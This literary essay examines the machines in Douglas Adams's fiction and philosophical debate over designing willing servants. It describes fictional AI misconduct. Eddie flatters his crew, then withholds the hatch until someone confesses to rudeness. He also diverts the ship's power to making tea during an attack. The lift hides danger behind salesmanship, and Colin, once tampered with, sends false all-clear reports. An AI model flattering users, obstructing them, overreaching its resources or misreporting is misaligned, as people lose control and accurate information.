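# Eddie, Genuine People Personalities and the Sirius Cybernetics Corporation in Douglas Adams's work

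## The comedy and the company that builds its machines, 1978–1984

The Sirius Cybernetics Corporation makes robots, computers, doors, lifts and drinks machines in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a science fiction comedy by the English writer Douglas Adams (1952–2001). Its products tend to work badly, and many have personalities that their users cannot stand. One of these is Eddie, the relentlessly cheerful computer of a stolen starship.

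According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Hitch Hiker's Guide to the Galaxy, The*, the comedy began on BBC Radio 4 with six half-hour episodes between 8 March and 12 April 1978, followed by a seventh that Christmas Eve and five more in January 1980. John Lloyd co-wrote the fifth and sixth episodes. Adams turned the early scripts into a novel, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in 1979 and based a second on the series, *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, in 1980. He published *Life, the Universe and Everything* in 1982, followed by *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish* two years later and *Mostly Harmless* in 1992. A BBC television series followed in 1981 and a feature film in 2005. According to the book site Goodreads, the five novels sold more than 15 million copies in Adams's lifetime.

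No two versions tell quite the same story. In his introduction to *The Ultimate Hitchhiker's Guide*, a one-volume edition of the novels, Adams explains that the second novel reworks radio episodes 7 to 12, then 5 and 6. The third flatly contradicts episodes 7 to 12, and the fourth "effectively contradicted everything to date, up to and including itself". Adams also moved the well-known lines about unhappy people and small green pieces of paper from the second radio episode to the opening of the first novel, according to WIST's *Quotations by* page on him, part of an online archive of sourced quotations. A statement about the corporation may therefore be true of one version and not another, so it needs a title and chapter.

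The first novel brings five characters together on one ship. Ford Prefect gets his friend Arthur Dent, an Englishman who works in local radio, off the Earth just as the Vogons, a race of brutal officials, demolish it to make way for a hyperspace bypass. Ford comes from a planet near Betelgeuse and does research for the Guide, the galactic travel handbook that gives the series its title. The Vogons find the two stowaways on their ship and throw them out of an airlock, and twenty-nine seconds later a passing starship, the Heart of Gold, picks them up. Zaphod Beeblebrox, the two-headed President of the Galaxy, stole the starship when he was supposed to be launching it. With him are Trillian, a human astrophysicist whom Arthur once tried to charm at a party in Islington, and Marvin, a very depressed robot.

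The Sirius Cybernetics Corporation makes Marvin, the ship's computer and the ship's doors. In chapter 11 Ford reads from a sales brochure about "the new GPP feature", short for Genuine People Personalities, which gives the corporation's machines human-like temperaments and feelings. Arthur thinks it sounds ghastly, and Marvin agrees. Two present-day terms help describe what the corporation has done. An engineered personality is a manner of speaking and behaving that a maker deliberately builds into a machine. Sycophancy is a machine's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate its user more than is warranted. A machine can have an engineered personality without being sycophantic, as Marvin does when he flatters nobody.

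### Marketing

Shortly before the brochure appears, Adams interrupts the story to give some definitions. According to the *Encyclopaedia Galactica*, the respectable reference work of his fictional galaxy, a robot is a machine built to do a man's work. The corporation's marketing division prefers "Your Plastic Pal Who's Fun To Be With". The Guide instead defines the marketing division. It calls the staff "a bunch of mindless jerks", predicts that they will be "the first against the wall when the revolution comes", and adds a footnote inviting applications for the post of robotics correspondent.

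A buyer could test a robot against the encyclopaedia's definition by checking whether it does the work. The slogan doesn't mention work. It promises that the owner will enjoy the robot's company, though the people who wrote it have not met the owner. Adams places the slogan with some malice, since in the line of dialogue just before the definitions Trillian growls that she cannot stand Marvin much longer.

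The insult "mindless jerks" is aimed only at the corporation's marketing division, as the fan-written wiki on Fandom also says. A few pages later, Marvin thanks the marketing division by name and says that building robots with Genuine People Personalities was their idea. They tried it out on him, and he calls himself "a personality prototype". Marvin bears a grudge and is the only witness, but if he is right, the feature began as a selling point, and nobody first asked whether a robot's owner would want it.

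The brochure fits his account. Ford sums up its tone as a lot of stuff about how the Universe can be yours, and the copywriter urges the purchaser to "be the envy of other major governments". The copywriter is still trying to sell the buyer a feeling, even though a ship that can cross the galaxy in no time at all might seem attractive enough without one.

The joke about the revolution has a second half. An edition of the *Encyclopaedia Galactica* that fell through a time warp from a thousand years in the future describes the marketing division as mindless jerks "who were the first against the wall when the revolution came". Only the tense of two verbs has changed from the Guide's version, turning its insulting prediction into a statement of history.

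The choice of books makes the joke funnier. In the preface to the first novel, Adams says the Guide has many omissions and contains much that is "apocryphal, or at least wildly inaccurate", but outsells the older, more pedestrian encyclopaedia because it is slightly cheaper and has DON'T PANIC on the cover. The threat therefore appears in a notoriously unreliable handbook, and its dull, careful rival confirms it ten centuries later, still using the words "mindless jerks". Adams leaves open whether either work copied the other, and the time warp makes copying possible in either direction.

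### Complaints

The complaints division, a separate body with a different fate, appears in chapter 2 of *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, where Arthur is trying to get tea from one of the corporation's drinks machines. The machine gives him a cup of something else and says "Share and Enjoy". He throws the cup away, and the machine gives him another and repeats the phrase. Adams then explains that this is the motto of the "hugely successful" complaints division, whose premises cover the main land masses of three medium-sized planets. It is the only part of the corporation to have made a consistent profit lately.

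A complaints department normally costs a company money, since someone has to answer the letters and pay for replacements. This gives management at least one selfish reason to want products that work. At the Sirius Cybernetics Corporation, the profit comes from complaints, so the company earns more when its machines fail. Adams never says how the division makes its money, whether by charging for repairs or for complaining itself, and the passage doesn't need the detail. Readers can estimate how often the products fail from the size of the division's offices.

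The division put up its motto in illuminated letters three miles high near its spaceport on the planet Eadrax. The letters were so heavy that the ground soon gave way, and they dropped nearly half their length into the offices of "many talented young complaints executives", now deceased. The upper halves still stick out, and in the local language they read "Go stick your head in a pig". The division now lights them only on special occasions.

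The joke is very economical. The sign is a typical product of the corporation, because somebody thought hard about the message and the lighting but not about whether the ground would hold it. The accident also makes the sign more accurate, since "Share and Enjoy" is a strange thing to tell people who have come to complain, and the wreckage is much closer to the service they can expect. Arthur has been getting the complaints division's motto from the drinks machine before he has managed to lodge a complaint.

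Fandom treats "Share and Enjoy" as the motto of the whole company and adds that only the complaints department survived a general economic implosion of the firm. The chapter ties the motto to the complaints division and implies only that the other divisions have had some bad years. The implosion may have a source elsewhere, since the versions differ so freely, but in the fourth novel the corporation still has salesmen among the stars.

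### The principle of the design flaws

One of those salesmen prompts Adams's most analytical passage about the company, in chapter 35 of *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish*. Ford arrives at Arthur's house exhausted and furious after travelling on a Sirius Cybernetics Corporation sales ship. He calls the firm's people the creeps of the cosmos and says their junky little machines either never work properly or "perform functions that no sane man would require of them" and then go beep to announce that they have finished.

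The narrator backs him up by quoting the Guide, in what he calls a moment of lucidity almost unique in its 5,975,509 pages. According to the Guide, it is easy to miss the "essential uselessness" of the corporation's products because of "the sense of achievement you get from getting them to work at all". From this Adams draws the rock-solid principle behind the company's success across the galaxy, which is that the products' "fundamental design flaws are completely hidden by their superficial design flaws".

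Adams does not define the two kinds of flaw, but the context makes the difference clear enough. A superficial flaw makes a machine hard to use, because it won't start, it jams or its instructions are wrong. A machine has a fundamental flaw when what it does is not worth having. Adams claims that superficial flaws make a useless product harder to reject, though one would normally expect a useless product that also breaks down to be easier to reject than one that runs smoothly.

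The only product Ford mentions by name is the Advanced Music Substitute System, which the salesman is supposed to sell to restaurants, lifts and wine bars. Suppose a hypothetical wine bar owner buys one and it doesn't work. The manual describes a different model, so he spends two evenings on the wiring before the system finally beeps and plays some music substitute. He is justifiably delighted to have got it running. But he should have asked when he bought it whether his customers wanted a substitute for music, and after two evenings' work he has lost sight of that question. If the system had played perfectly from the start, he would have had nothing to do except listen to it, and he would have sent it back by the weekend.

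The small faults in a Sirius Cybernetics product keep people from noticing the large one only if owners can overcome them. Arthur never gets a decent drink from the machine by his own efforts, so he has no sense of achievement to blind him and sees exactly how bad the product is. The ideal product would therefore break down just often enough to keep its owner busy, and the company would be foolish to fix the small faults.

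Adams had used a similar idea before. In chapter 12 of the first novel, Zaphod listens to a very advanced radio. Older radios had buttons and dials, and later ones had touch-sensitive panels. With this one, the listener waves a hand in the general direction of the components and hopes. This saves effort, but anyone who wants to stay on the same programme has to sit infuriatingly still. Zaphod sits still to hear gunk music, with news bulletins edited to fit the rhythm. Adams does not name the radio's manufacturer, but here too the controls are so absorbing that the awfulness of the programme becomes secondary.

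Adams later remarked that people are stuck with technology when what they want is "stuff that works", a line WIST traces to the posthumous collection *The Salmon of Doubt* (2002). The 1984 principle is harsher, because the wine-bar owner believes he already has stuff that works.

Adams is laughing at the pleasure of despising gadgets as well as at the gadgets, so Ford's rant can't be taken entirely at face value. Before quoting the Guide, the narrator calls Ford's opinion a respectable view held by right-thinking people, who are recognisable as right-thinking mainly because they hold it. The principle is also a joke, and the only evidence for it is the success of an imaginary company.

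### Who gains from a good machine

These passages come from three books written over about five years, and Adams says that when he finished one episode of the radio series he had no idea what the next would contain. There is no reason to expect a theory of the firm from a writer who worked that way. The passages also disagree about how well the corporation does. In the 1980 book only its complaints division makes a consistent profit, while in the 1984 book it enjoys success throughout the galaxy. A reader could reconcile the two by supposing that the corporation is successful because its machines are so numerous and profits because so many of them go wrong, but the passages don't say this.

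The jokes are surprisingly consistent about the company's incentives. Its staff do their jobs well, but none of them would be better off if the machines were worth owning. The marketing division sells robots as companions, and its work is finished before the buyer has spent an evening with one. If a planet has no restaurants, lifts or wine bars to put his systems in, the salesman in the fourth novel has orders to speed up its civilisation until it does. After the sale, small faults keep the customer occupied, and if he loses patience with them, he can turn to the complaints division, which makes a profit.

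The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction assigns *Hitchhiker's* to an English school of deadpan, somewhat cruel humour, which starts from the premise that the universe is arbitrary and unkind. The fate of the Earth fits that premise very well. The Sirius Cybernetics Corporation has an unusual place in the series because its drinks machine is unkind but not arbitrarily so, since a prosperous company manufactures it.

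Because complaints only help the company's balance sheet, a dissatisfied customer has very little to threaten it with. Ford, who understands the company better than anyone else in the books, doesn't write in to complain. He puts the salesman into suspended animation, sets the ship circling an obscure moon and connects it by telephone to the London speaking clock, so that it fills with beeps. He tells Arthur that, with a bit of luck, the phone bill will bankrupt the company.

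## Eddie, the sighing doors and the other machines with feelings, 1978–1992

### The doors

The doors of the Heart of Gold are the simplest of the corporation's machines with feelings. In chapter 11 of the first novel, Marvin steps through one while Ford and Arthur are looking at the sales brochure, and he mimics the brochure's style. He says that all the ship's doors have "a cheerful and sunny disposition" and that they take pleasure in opening and satisfaction in closing "with the knowledge of a job well done". The door then shuts with a contented noise that Adams spells "Hummmmmmmyummmmmmm ah!" In chapter 13 the door to the bridge thanks Marvin "for making a simple door very happy".

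The doors work perfectly well, opening when someone comes and closing afterwards. The corporation also made them enjoy their work and express that enjoyment aloud, which gets nobody through any faster. The thanks are worse than the sigh because thanks normally call for some sort of reply, so a person on the way to the bridge has a small social obligation to the door.

It is less clear how much anybody minds. Marvin certainly does. He can tell that a door is about to open by its "intolerable air of smugness", and he briefly considers attacking one. But when the bridge door expresses its gratitude, Ford and Arthur only look at each other and shrug. Marvin, who is also one of the corporation's products, loathes almost everything, so his dislike of the doors is weak evidence of what other users think.

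Marvin is the prototype of the same feature. If the corporation wanted personalities like those of real people, his is the more convincing, although he is usually considered the failure, because people are far more often miserable in jobs far beneath them than delighted to close a door. He fails as a product because his feelings make work for everyone else. When Trillian sends him to fetch the two hitchhikers, he says he won't enjoy it, and Zaphod shouts that she isn't asking him to enjoy it, just to do it. An ordinary machine would then obey, but Marvin asks whether he is getting them down, and Trillian has to reassure him three times before he will leave.

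### Eddie

Eddie controls every part of the ship, so the crew can't walk away from him as they can from a door. David Tate played him on the radio, according to douglasadams.eu's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy Original Radio Series*. In the first novel, Eddie appears in chapter 12, when Zaphod wants to calculate the odds against picking up Ford and Arthur. Eddie says "Hi there!" and prints the same words on ticker tape. Zaphod has worked with him only briefly but already loathes him. When Eddie promises to help with any problem at all, "brash and cheery as if it was selling detergent", Zaphod decides to use a pencil and paper.

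At this point the trouble with Eddie is that he talks when nobody wants him to. Zaphod asks for a calculation and has to sit through a greeting and a promise first. He can't do the sum himself, so he calls Eddie back, and Eddie tells him he only wants to make his day "nicer and nicer and nicer". Eddie then says that telephone numbers govern most people's lives, and Zaphod asks if he has flipped. Trillian gasps, because the odds against the rescue are also the telephone number of the Islington flat where she met Arthur. Eddie tries to finish his sentence, but she tells him not to bother. He has something useful to say for once, but the crew are already in the habit of cutting him off.

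Eddie's manner also makes him less credible. In chapter 16 he announces that he is "feeling just great" and expects to get a bundle of kicks out of any programme the crew run through him. Asked for the ship's position, he reports that they are orbiting the legendary planet of Magrathea, three hundred miles up. Ford, who thinks Magrathea is a fairy story, replies that he wouldn't trust that computer to speak his weight. Eddie takes the insult as a request and says he can certainly do that, and can even work out Ford's personality problems "to ten decimal places if it will help". The narrator confirms a few pages later that the planet is Magrathea. Ford had other reasons for doubting it, but a less excitable computer might have helped Zaphod more in the argument.

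Eddie flatters the crew by professing delight at serving them. He never tells Zaphod that he is clever or that his plans are good, though Zaphod would have enjoyed hearing it. Eddie professes this delight even though the crew stole the ship, and he would presumably do the same for anyone on board, so the compliment means very little.

In chapter 17 an ancient defence system on Magrathea fires two nuclear missiles at the ship. Zaphod asks what evasive action they can take, and Eddie says he's afraid there is none. He tells them that something is jamming his guidance system, that impact is forty-five seconds away, and that they may call him Eddie if it will help them to relax. He gives them manual control, which none of them knows how to use, and wishes them luck. Then he sings "You'll Never Walk Alone", breaking off to give a revised time of impact.

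Here the fault is that Eddie's tone doesn't fit the situation. He announces the crew's approaching death in the voice he uses to report their altitude. Adams repeats the joke with the planet's recorded message, which thanks the visitors for their interest and describes the nuclear warheads as "merely a courtesy detail". Both voices keep up the manners of customer service whatever is about to happen to the customer. Eddie's song also gets in the way. While he sings, Arthur suggests turning on the Improbability Drive, and Trillian has to shout twice to ask whether anyone knows why he can't. Eddie might know, but he is still singing the last line. Arthur turns the drive on anyway, and the missiles become a whale and a bowl of petunias.

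Eddie's manner is sycophantic, but in these chapters he never tells the crew something false because they would like to hear it. His news about Magrathea pleases Zaphod, but it is true. When Zaphod gets excited about a voice from the planet, Eddie tells him that it is just a five-million-year-old tape. He reports the missiles at once and keeps the crew updated. He never mentions the Improbability Drive as a way out, though it does save them, but that omission was hardly going to please anyone. His promise to solve any problem is an advertiser's exaggeration. His claims to be feeling great can't be checked, and may well be accurate if the corporation built him to feel that way. The crew find his manner so irritating that they hardly notice he is honest about the facts.

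Zaphod responds in chapter 19 by switching on the emergency back-up personality, which he thinks "might work out better". When the crew reach the airlock, they find that Eddie now has a matriarchal voice. He calls them boys, wants them "wrapped up snug and warm" and forbids them to play with any naughty bug-eyed monsters. Zaphod mutters that they might be better off with a slide rule. Eddie demands to know who said that and won't open the hatch until the culprit owns up.

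Eddie's new fault is obstructing the crew for their own good, which is more serious than the singing because it lets the machine overrule them. His advice to dress warmly is sound, since an icy wind hits the crew as soon as the hatch opens. But he keeps the hatch shut because somebody was rude, having moved without any apparent difficulty from looking after the crew to disciplining them. The cheerful Eddie responded to Ford's insult by offering extra services, while the matronly Eddie wants a confession for much the same offence.

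Zaphod tries to think of a subtle argument, gives up, and threatens to reprogram Eddie's data banks "with a very large axe". Eddie considers this, says they will all have to work at their relationship, and opens the hatch. As they leave, he calls after them that it will all end in tears.

Zaphod had treated Eddie's bad temperament as a single defect that he could cure by switching to another personality. The switch ended the flattery, but the unwanted talk continued in the equally unsuitable tone of a schoolmistress, and this new personality controlled the exit. Zaphod wanted a computer that did sums and opened doors, and neither personality met that need. Adams never explains how the cheerful Eddie returns, but by the second novel Zaphod is having blazing rows with him again.

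### The tea

Adams describes the Sirius Cybernetics Corporation's drinks machine, the Nutri-Matic, in chapter 17 of the first novel. When someone presses the button, it examines their taste buds, analyses their metabolism and sends small experimental signals to the taste centres of their brain to find out what the person would enjoy. It then produces a cup of liquid that is "almost, but not quite, entirely unlike tea", regardless of the results.

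Arthur finds the liquid reviving at first. By chapter 2 of the next book, *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, he has gone off it and tells the machine that it tastes filthy. The machine replies that it has tailored the drink to his personal requirements for nutrition and pleasure. Arthur asks if that makes him a masochist on a diet, and the machine suggests that if he has enjoyed the drink he might share it with his friends. It cannot take in a complaint because it has already measured his pleasure and concluded that he is enjoying the drink.

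After six cups, Arthur sits down and tells the machine about tea. He covers India, China and Ceylon, leaves drying in the sun, silver teapots, summer afternoons on the lawn, the importance of putting the milk in first and, briefly, the history of the East India Company. The machine checks that he wants the taste of dried leaves boiled in water, with milk squirted out of a cow. All the "cheerful burbling" then goes out of its voice, and it says tersely that it is going to need some help. The machine drops its personality once it has a real job to do, though Adams doesn't comment on the change.

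The Nutri-Matic calls on Eddie for help, and the two machines link their logic circuits and fall silent. Arthur thumps the Nutri-Matic, gets no response and wanders up to the bridge, where he finds the others kicking the computer and a Vogon warship on the screen. Zaphod tries the ordinary drive and then the Improbability Drive, but both cut out. Eddie has told them that all his circuits are occupied. Arthur, increasingly suspecting that he is to blame, asks whether the computer said what was occupying it. Eddie interrupts to say that he is dealing with the tea problem, that it's "a biggy", and that he'll be with them in a while. The Vogons open fire. The force-shield is getting only the energy that Eddie doesn't need for thinking about tea, and Ford expects it to last four minutes.

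The Folio Society's summary of *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* simplifies the scene by having Arthur ask the ship's computer for the tea, but this leaves out a step. Arthur makes a modest request of a drinks machine, which passes it to the computer that runs everything, and nobody checks how much of the ship's resources it can safely use. The corporation's machines first ignore what Arthur wants, then work on nothing else. Eddie's personality isn't really to blame, since a humourless computer with the same priorities would have left the crew just as defenceless. His personality adds only the breezy promise to get back to them.

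In the end the ghost of Zaphod's great-grandfather rescues the crew. He disapproves of almost everything about them, but says he approves when he hears that the computer is trying to make tea. Afterwards they find a tray on the Nutri-Matic's delivery plate, holding a silver teapot full of the best tea Arthur has ever tasted. The machine had been able to make good tea all along, but only when nobody needed the ship for anything else.

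### The lift that prefers down

In chapter 6 of the same novel, Zaphod needs to reach the fifteenth floor of the Guide's offices, where the corporation has just installed new lifts called Happy Vertical People Transporters. One of them greets him sweetly and recommends several other lifts. Zaphod asks what else it does besides talk, and it says that it goes up or down. He asks for up. The lift says that down is very nice and asks if he has considered "all the possibilities that down might offer". When he presses it for examples, it can think only of the basement, the microfiles and the heating system.

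The lift is frightened because it can see that something terrible is about to happen upstairs. The corporation's lifts can see dimly into the immediate future, so that they arrive at the right floor before anyone knows they want a lift. Every other lift in the building is already hurtling towards the ground. Soon after Zaphod gets out, the building comes under bombardment.

The lift gives Zaphod excellent advice, but does it very badly. It tries salesmanship, in a voice like "honey on biscuits", when it could have told him at the start that it was afraid of what was coming. Zaphod thinks it just has a silly preference, and Marvin has to point out that it is afraid. Eddie at least made true statements, though his cheerfulness made them hard to take seriously, whereas the lift's pleasant manner hides the one fact Zaphod needs.

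Adams explains that foresight was supposed to eliminate the "tedious chatting, relaxing, and making friends" that people used to do while they waited for lifts. The company replaced this conversation between passengers with a lift that talks. It also made the lifts intelligent, though they could only go up or down. Many became frustrated, experimented with going sideways, demanded a part in decision-making and finally took to squatting in basements and sulking. A hitchhiker short of money in the Sirius star system can now earn some by counselling them.

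### Colin

*Mostly Harmless* (1992) contains Adams's fullest account of how a machine's feelings might work. According to chapter 6, scientists discovered that programmers could throw away vast amounts of code covering everything a robot might have to do. They only had to make the robot capable of being bored or happy and set a few conditions for each. The robot would work out the rest.

Colin is a flying security robot about the size of a small melon. The corporation may not have built all of him, but the novel describes his motion sensors as the usual Sirius Cybernetics garbage. He is happy when he can move about and see things, and happiest when he sees something moving that shouldn't be, because then he can report it. This is a rather good design, because his pleasure depends on the state of the building, and pursuing that pleasure leads him to guard it.

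While breaking into the Guide's offices, Ford distracts the robot Colin with a toy arrow and throws a towel over him. He takes out the chip that holds the conditions for happiness and bridges the socket with a piece of wire. "Now the robot would be happy whatever happened," Adams writes. Colin rises ecstatically into the air, greets Ford by name and reports to central control that everything is for the best in this best of all possible worlds, and the alarms stop.

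Colin gives Ford a false report, which Eddie never does. Everything does seem delightful to Colin, so he isn't lying, but his approval no longer depends on anything around him. When Ford asks what the place was like before it changed, Colin says "Scrumptious", and he is just as fond of the changes. He tells Ford that the Guide has new management but can't tell him whether this is good or bad, which is what Ford most wants to know.

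In chapter 8 Ford takes Colin down through the building, and Colin fills the security circuits with goodwill. Lifts go where they shouldn't and "positively obsequious doors" open without question. Doors that respond to good cheer are poor security, because anyone who brings enough of it can open them. The method fails only in the lowest levels, where the doors are grim and Colin is getting tired. Ford kicks one open, goes in and gets into the company's financial system.

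### Whether a contented door has anything to complain about

The crew of the Heart of Gold worry about how the machines affect them, but Adams also gives readers reason to wonder how the corporation has treated the machines. A door might sigh because someone installed a recording of a sigh, in which case the sound harms no one, though it bothers Marvin. But if the doors really enjoy opening, the company has made creatures with feelings and made them want exactly what suits the customer.

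In *Designing People to Serve*, the philosopher Steve Petersen defends making such creatures, and his footnotes refer to Adams so often that Petersen calls him a leitmotif. Petersen supposes that a robot could be a person, with the same moral standing as a human being. He imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can make a person with any built-in desires at the press of a button, and asks which buttons it would be wrong to press.

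Petersen first imagines making a person much like anyone else, which seems no worse than having a child. He then imagines making one with an unusual love of mathematics or sculpture. Evolution might some day produce people like that, and he doesn't see how an exact copy could be less free merely because somebody designed it. He applies the same reasoning to a person who loves helping others, and then to one whose great joy is clean laundry. If the desire is really the robot's own, he argues, its owners are not using it merely as a means to their ends, because it is pursuing its own ends too.

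A critic may object that a life of laundry is a poor one and that designing someone for it is cruel. Petersen replies that it is hard to say who has suffered the cruelty. The laundry robot didn't exist before it had its desires, and if the maker had pressed the sculptor button instead, a different robot would have existed. He grants that making a worse life when a better one was available may still be wrong, but argues that adding a worthwhile life to the world usually isn't.

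Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, take the opposite side. They argue that if an artificial being deserves as much moral consideration as a human, its makers should give it self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than the ones they chose for it. They worry most about the temptation to build servants who will cheerfully sacrifice themselves. Such servants would be convenient, and their cheerfulness would make it easy for their owners to believe that nothing was wrong. Colin comes close to their example, since Ford's plan for bursting into the editor-in-chief's office relies on him being "suicidally delighted" to draw the gunfire, though nobody shoots. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, likewise argues that designing willing servants with moral status would violate their autonomy, and *What's Wrong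 with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) rejects programming obedient servants with human-level intelligence.

The two sides are closer than they look. Petersen accepts that a person must be able to reflect on a built-in desire and perhaps reason their way out of it, and that it would be wrong to make them keep working if they did. His example is the sulking lifts. He also thinks it wrong to design someone for a predictably miserable life, such as Marvin's. The two sides still disagree about whether the ability to change one's mind is worth much when the designer has made a change of mind about as likely as a human giving up food. Petersen thinks it may be enough, since humans didn't choose their appetites either. That seems too quick, because nobody gave humans their appetites in order to benefit from them, whereas a designer who benefits from a servant's contentment has a reason to make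 doubts as rare as possible. Petersen admits that he can't always shake the feeling that there is "something ethically fishy" about the whole idea.

Adams had already taken the idea to its extreme with an animal that wants diners to eat it and can tell them so. Even Petersen thinks this case is probably impermissible.

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Joanna Bryson argues that companies should build and market robots as property, not as companions. This would avoid the problem by ruling out Genuine People Personalities. Schwitzgebel and Garza also recommend against creating an artificial being when it is unclear whether it would deserve human-like consideration. A simple door probably falls well short of deserving it, but the lifts, which can foresee the future and want a say in decisions, are harder to dismiss.

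Petersen says that if everyone stopped wearing clothes, people would have a duty to give the laundry robot some unnecessarily dirty ones. By the same reasoning, if the doors do have feelings that matter, the crew of the Heart of Gold ought to walk through a few of them now and then.

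## Adams's own talking software, 1984–1998

Adams also wrote for real computers. In 1984 he and Steve Meretzky, a designer at the American software company Infocom, turned part of the first novel into a text-only computer game. The player controls Arthur by typing short commands such as "take screwdriver", and the program prints what happens next.

One of the game's puzzles is the door to Marvin's room on the Heart of Gold, which won't open until the player impresses it with some evidence of intelligence. The game lists "no tea" among the player's possessions, and the solution is to hold tea and no tea at the same time. Unlike the grateful doors in the novel, this one looks down on Arthur. In *Starship trouper*, a 1998 Salon interview, Adams recalls the pleasure of "a virtual conversation between player and machine".

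### The Electric Monk

*Dirk Gently's Holistic Detective Agency* (1987), a novel outside the *Hitchhiker's* series, features an Electric Monk, a machine that believes things for its owner, just as a video recorder watches television for its owner. The Monk in the story has developed a fault and believes things more or less at random, including that a whole valley is pink.

The makers wanted the early models to be "instantly recognizable as artificial objects". Adams explains that nobody would want a video recorder that lounged on the sofa all day, watching television, drinking beer and sending out for pizzas. Mathew Patterson, writing for the customer-service software company Help Scout, applies the principle to chatbots with human names. He argues that people who know they are dealing with a machine can expect information and endless patience from it, and can look for a person when they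 want sympathy or need someone to bend a rule.

This is a good reason for the rule, but Adams gives a slightly different one. His joke is about resentment, since an owner who saw what looked like a person on the sofa might start to wonder who was working for whom. The rule matters more for a machine with a personality because people normally recognise one another by greetings, preferences and hurt feelings. It matters even more for a Monk, because a Monk that passed for a person would look like another sincere believer in whatever its owner had told it to believe.

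Adams then makes the rule fail. The Monk's makers are not human, so they gave it two legs, two eyes, a single nose and smooth pinkish skin to make it look artificial. On Earth, people take it for a man. The rule wouldn't have helped the crew of the Heart of Gold either, because they dislike Eddie without ever mistaking him for a person.

### Hyperland

In *Hyperland*, a fifty-minute BBC documentary first shown on 21 September 1990, Adams cast himself as the annoyed user. He falls asleep after complaining about television and dreams of a better use for the technology. The actor Tom Baker appears in the dream as a software agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. *Episode Twenty Three* (2014), an issue of the newsletter Things That Caught My Attention that goes through the film scene by scene, describes an agent who fetches and carries, never tires, has a completely customisable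 personality, and gives Adams instant access to any digital information in the world. When the agent asks if there is anything he can do for "Mr. Adams, sir", Adams tells him to "stop being so obsequious for a start".

The agent responds with a control panel. One slider sets his manner anywhere between curt and servile, and other controls change his clothes and species. The software then crashes, with the usual promise that the next version will be more reliable. Zaphod could only switch Eddie from one personality to another, whereas Adams gives himself a range of manners to choose from. But the agent starts out servile, so the imaginary software company still thought customers would like servility.

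Adams wants a guide who will let him explore and will explain things when asked. He taps his way from the Atlantic to literature, then to Coleridge and "Kubla Khan", where he meets Ted Nelson, the hypertext pioneer who named his Xanadu project after the place in the poem. Adams asks why Nelson has turned up, and the agent says he likes to arrange meaningful coincidences. Elsewhere Adams asks how to go back, complains that he is completely lost, and asks whether everything interconnects. The agent gives him useful answers each time, and they don't depend on calling him "sir".

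The agent talks just as much when it is less servile. When Adams mentions the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, the agent has already scanned all of Vonnegut's work. It correctly guesses that Adams is thinking of Vonnegut's theory that stories have shapes, then plots creation myths on Vonnegut's graph while Adams struggles to interrupt. The newsletter Things That Caught My Attention finds this irritating and assumes that Adams, who wrote the script, meant it to be. Later in the film, one of two computer animators suggests that a fridge could moan at anyone who walked into the kitchen and ignored it. The newsletter raises the possibility that this was a dig at the Sirius Cybernetics Corporation.

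### Starship Titanic

Adams later made a crew of talking machines for the game *Starship Titanic*, released in April 1998 by the Digital Village, a company he had co-founded. The game grew from half a page in chapter 10 of *Life, the Universe and Everything* about a luxury liner that vanishes soon after its launch. According to Popular Science's *The improbable voyage of Starship Titanic*, the publisher Simon & Schuster put up $2 million. In the game, the ship crashes into the player's house. A saboteur has disabled Titania, the intelligence that navigates the ship, and scrambled the robots that serve the passengers. The player has to talk to these robots to find out how to repair the ship.

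Adams had admired *Myst*, a puzzle game set in a beautiful and almost deserted world, but he missed the "real sense of being locked in a conversation with the software". He told The Independent that games had lost engagement by retreating into pointing and clicking, and that he "wanted to rescue that through character", although twenty years earlier he had invented a company that ruins its machines by giving them characters.

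In *Starship Titanic* the player types whatever they like, instead of choosing from a menu of things to say as in many games of the time. A program called SpookiTalk then picks a reply from more than 10,000 lines recorded by actors. *Popular Science* describes it as matching keywords to a suitable line, unlike present-day chatbots, which build a reply from probabilities.

The matching seems to have been more elaborate than that. ScummVM, a project that keeps old games running on modern computers, has re-created the game's engine, and its code is good, though indirect, evidence of how the original worked. The parser, which analyses what the player types, first puts the words into lower case and replaces common slang with full equivalents, according to ScummVM's *Titanic::TTparser Class Reference*. ScummVM's *tt_parser.h* also has steps for contractions, emoticons and numbers. The parser then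 identifies parts of the meaning, such as who is acting, on what object and where, and checks what any pronoun refers to. Each robot has its own script, which uses the result to choose a response.

If a player types "Where's he put it?", the program can easily expand "where's", but it needs the earlier conversation to identify "he" and "it". Even if it identifies both correctly, it can give a sensible answer only if somebody wrote and recorded one.

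CahootsMalone's bug report on the re-created version of *Starship Titanic* describes a fault that shows how much the replies depend on their order. When a player asks the ship's receptionist, the DeskBot, about the BellBot, she should call him a "lampstandy kind of bot" and add that she could say more. If the player then types "say more", she should continue with the next piece of gossip, but in the faulty version she said she didn't understand. The program can interpret that request only if it has kept track of what she said last.

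### Robots with adjustable moods

Adams told Salon that writing the robots was just like writing a book. He started with a character and made many notes on small things the character would say and how he would react. A novelist then has to invent situations that bring these out, but in the game, as the interviewer points out, the player creates the situations and the notes become the text. Salon credits the dialogue to Adams and two co-authors, but Kotaku Australia reports that Neil Richards, Debbie Barham and Michael Bywater wrote most of the script, so a particular joke may well not be Adams's.

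Few of these robots are eager to please, whoever wrote them. Marsinta, the DeskBot, is extremely rude, and the player needs her for an upgrade from third class. Nobby, who runs the lift, drones on about the war. Fentible, the DoorBot, is gracious but forgets everything, and the maître d' is charming until someone contradicts him. Like the door in the 1984 game, they often make the player work for their help.

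Dials on the player's screen show each robot's state. According to Veasey's player's guide, *Starship Titanic* (1998), one dial shows the robot's disposition towards the player and another shows its "Cellpoint" setting, which seems to determine what the robot can do. A third appears to show how useful the robot currently is. According to UHS's *Starship Titanic Hints*, politeness makes the robots more helpful. The BarBot's script in ScummVM's *barbot_script.h* has a routine for adjusting his dials, so a conversation could presumably change his mood.

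Players can also change the settings directly. The ship has a room of sculptures, each representing a robot, with sliders that alter that robot's temperament. A player who wants to travel first class can improve Marsinta's mood there, then return to her desk and ask again. The maître d' and the ship's parrot have no such controls. Like Eddie, the BarBot has an emergency back-up personality, which appears if the player has altered the BarBot's settings before it mixes a particular drink.

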